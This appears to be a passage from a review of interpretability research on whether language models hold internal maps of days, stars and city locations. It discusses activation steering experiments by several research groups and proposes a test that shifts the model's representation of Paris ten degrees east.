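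Gupta and colleagues also tested an idea from Engels and colleagues, who had found that the representation of "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. If the gaps between days represented the hour, moving an activation towards the next day should make the predicted hour later. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by about a minute at most. Moving the activation equally far outside the plane of the circle, in a direction that separates late from early, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model evidently uses the hour, but does not get it from positions on the circle of days.

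It is unclear whether a model's output would also change in steps as the position on its internal map changes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. There are thousands of towns between Paris and Madrid, however, so training may have favored a smooth response to position.

### Accurate coordinates without a clear sphere

Some models can state the positions of stars much more accurately than those positions can be decoded from their activations. The sky sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich decoded from seven models was weakest in gpt-oss-120b. Yet when they asked this model directly for right ascension and declination, it placed over 70% of objects within 1 degree. The other models that can reason before answering did about as well, although the spheres in their activations had median errors of 12 degrees or more. Spheres with errors this large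 could not alone have supplied such accurate coordinates. The models may have memorised them as digits from a catalogue.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the models could think before stating coordinates, while the activations came from unfinished sentences that they read without thinking. The probe also used only the first eight principal components, so gpt-oss-120b may hold positions elsewhere. The sphere became even harder to read when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the chat format on which OpenAI had trained the model, so the unfamiliar format of the original prompts does not seem to be the problem.

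It is also possible that the other models use the sphere for a different purpose, such as naming a neighbouring star. One could test this by asking all seven models to name neighbouring stars without letting them reason first. If gpt-oss-120b did as well as the rest, that task would not require a clear sphere either.

Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2, but the model answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

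### Pushing Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. They then changed Tokyo's activation in an earlier layer until a linear probe placed it closer to Buenos Aires. Scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the classifier still predicted Japan.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses an internal map, but country labels alone would produce the same shifts. With such labels, the probe's weights for latitude and longitude are each country's label multiplied by its coordinates. Buenos Aires is about 70 degrees south and 198 degrees west of Tokyo. Pushing the readout in that direction changes each country's label in proportion to

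−70 × latitude − 198 × longitude,

which is about +15,000 for Argentina and −30,000 for Japan. The label for Argentina therefore gets stronger and the label for Japan gets weaker, even though the only map is in the probe.

In another experiment, GPT-Neo completed sentences ending in "is located in the country of". Pushing the activations towards the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while pushing them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The large drop is hard to interpret because there is no limit to how far activations can be pushed away from the truth, and after 80 steps they may have been unlike anything the model normally produces. Random changes of the same size, which had no effect in the classifier experiment, would have been a useful comparison here.

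### Moving Paris ten degrees east

Naming a country is a poor test of a map, because a label is enough to do it. Distances and directions are better, since moving one city changes them all in ways that a map predicts. If Paris moved 10 degrees east, a model that computes with positions should give roughly these answers:

| City | From Paris | From Paris after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 1,050 km, southwest | 1,570 km, southwest |
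| Berlin | 880 km, northeast | 410 km, north |
| Rome | 1,110 km, southeast | 770 km, south |

Madrid gets further away while Berlin and Rome get closer, so a vector that merely makes the model say larger numbers would fail.

The experimenter would need a model that answers such questions well without writing out its reasoning. They would make the change at the last token of "Paris", in a layer where the model has recalled the location but not yet passed it on to later tokens. For a coordinate code, they should estimate the vector for one degree east from how other towns' activations change with longitude, not from a probe's weights. For a wave code, the change would be a rotation instead.

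Regensburg, in Bavaria, is close to where Paris would end up, so replacing Paris's whole activation with Regensburg's would show how large an effect to expect from the move. But it would probably also stop the model from saying that Paris has the Eiffel Tower, which a successful move should not do.

Shifting the model's representation of Paris into Germany could change its answers by strengthening a label for Germany rather than by changing a position, so some shifts should stay within one country. Brest, for example, could move 5 degrees east and still be in France. The experimenter could also search for the single location that best fits all the model's answers. If the answers agree on one location, even one short of the target, the model is probably using a position. If each answer implies a different location, the shift has probably disturbed several separate associations.

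The experimenter could test symmetry more directly by giving Paris and Madrid the same short shift, or the same quarter-turn about a single point, and checking whether the model's answers about the pair follow the first section's rules for distances and directions.

A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. The model might keep a second copy of the location in a part of the activation that the experimenter left alone, or it might have memorised the distance from Paris to Madrid. Small towns would be better subjects than capitals because few texts state the distances between small towns.
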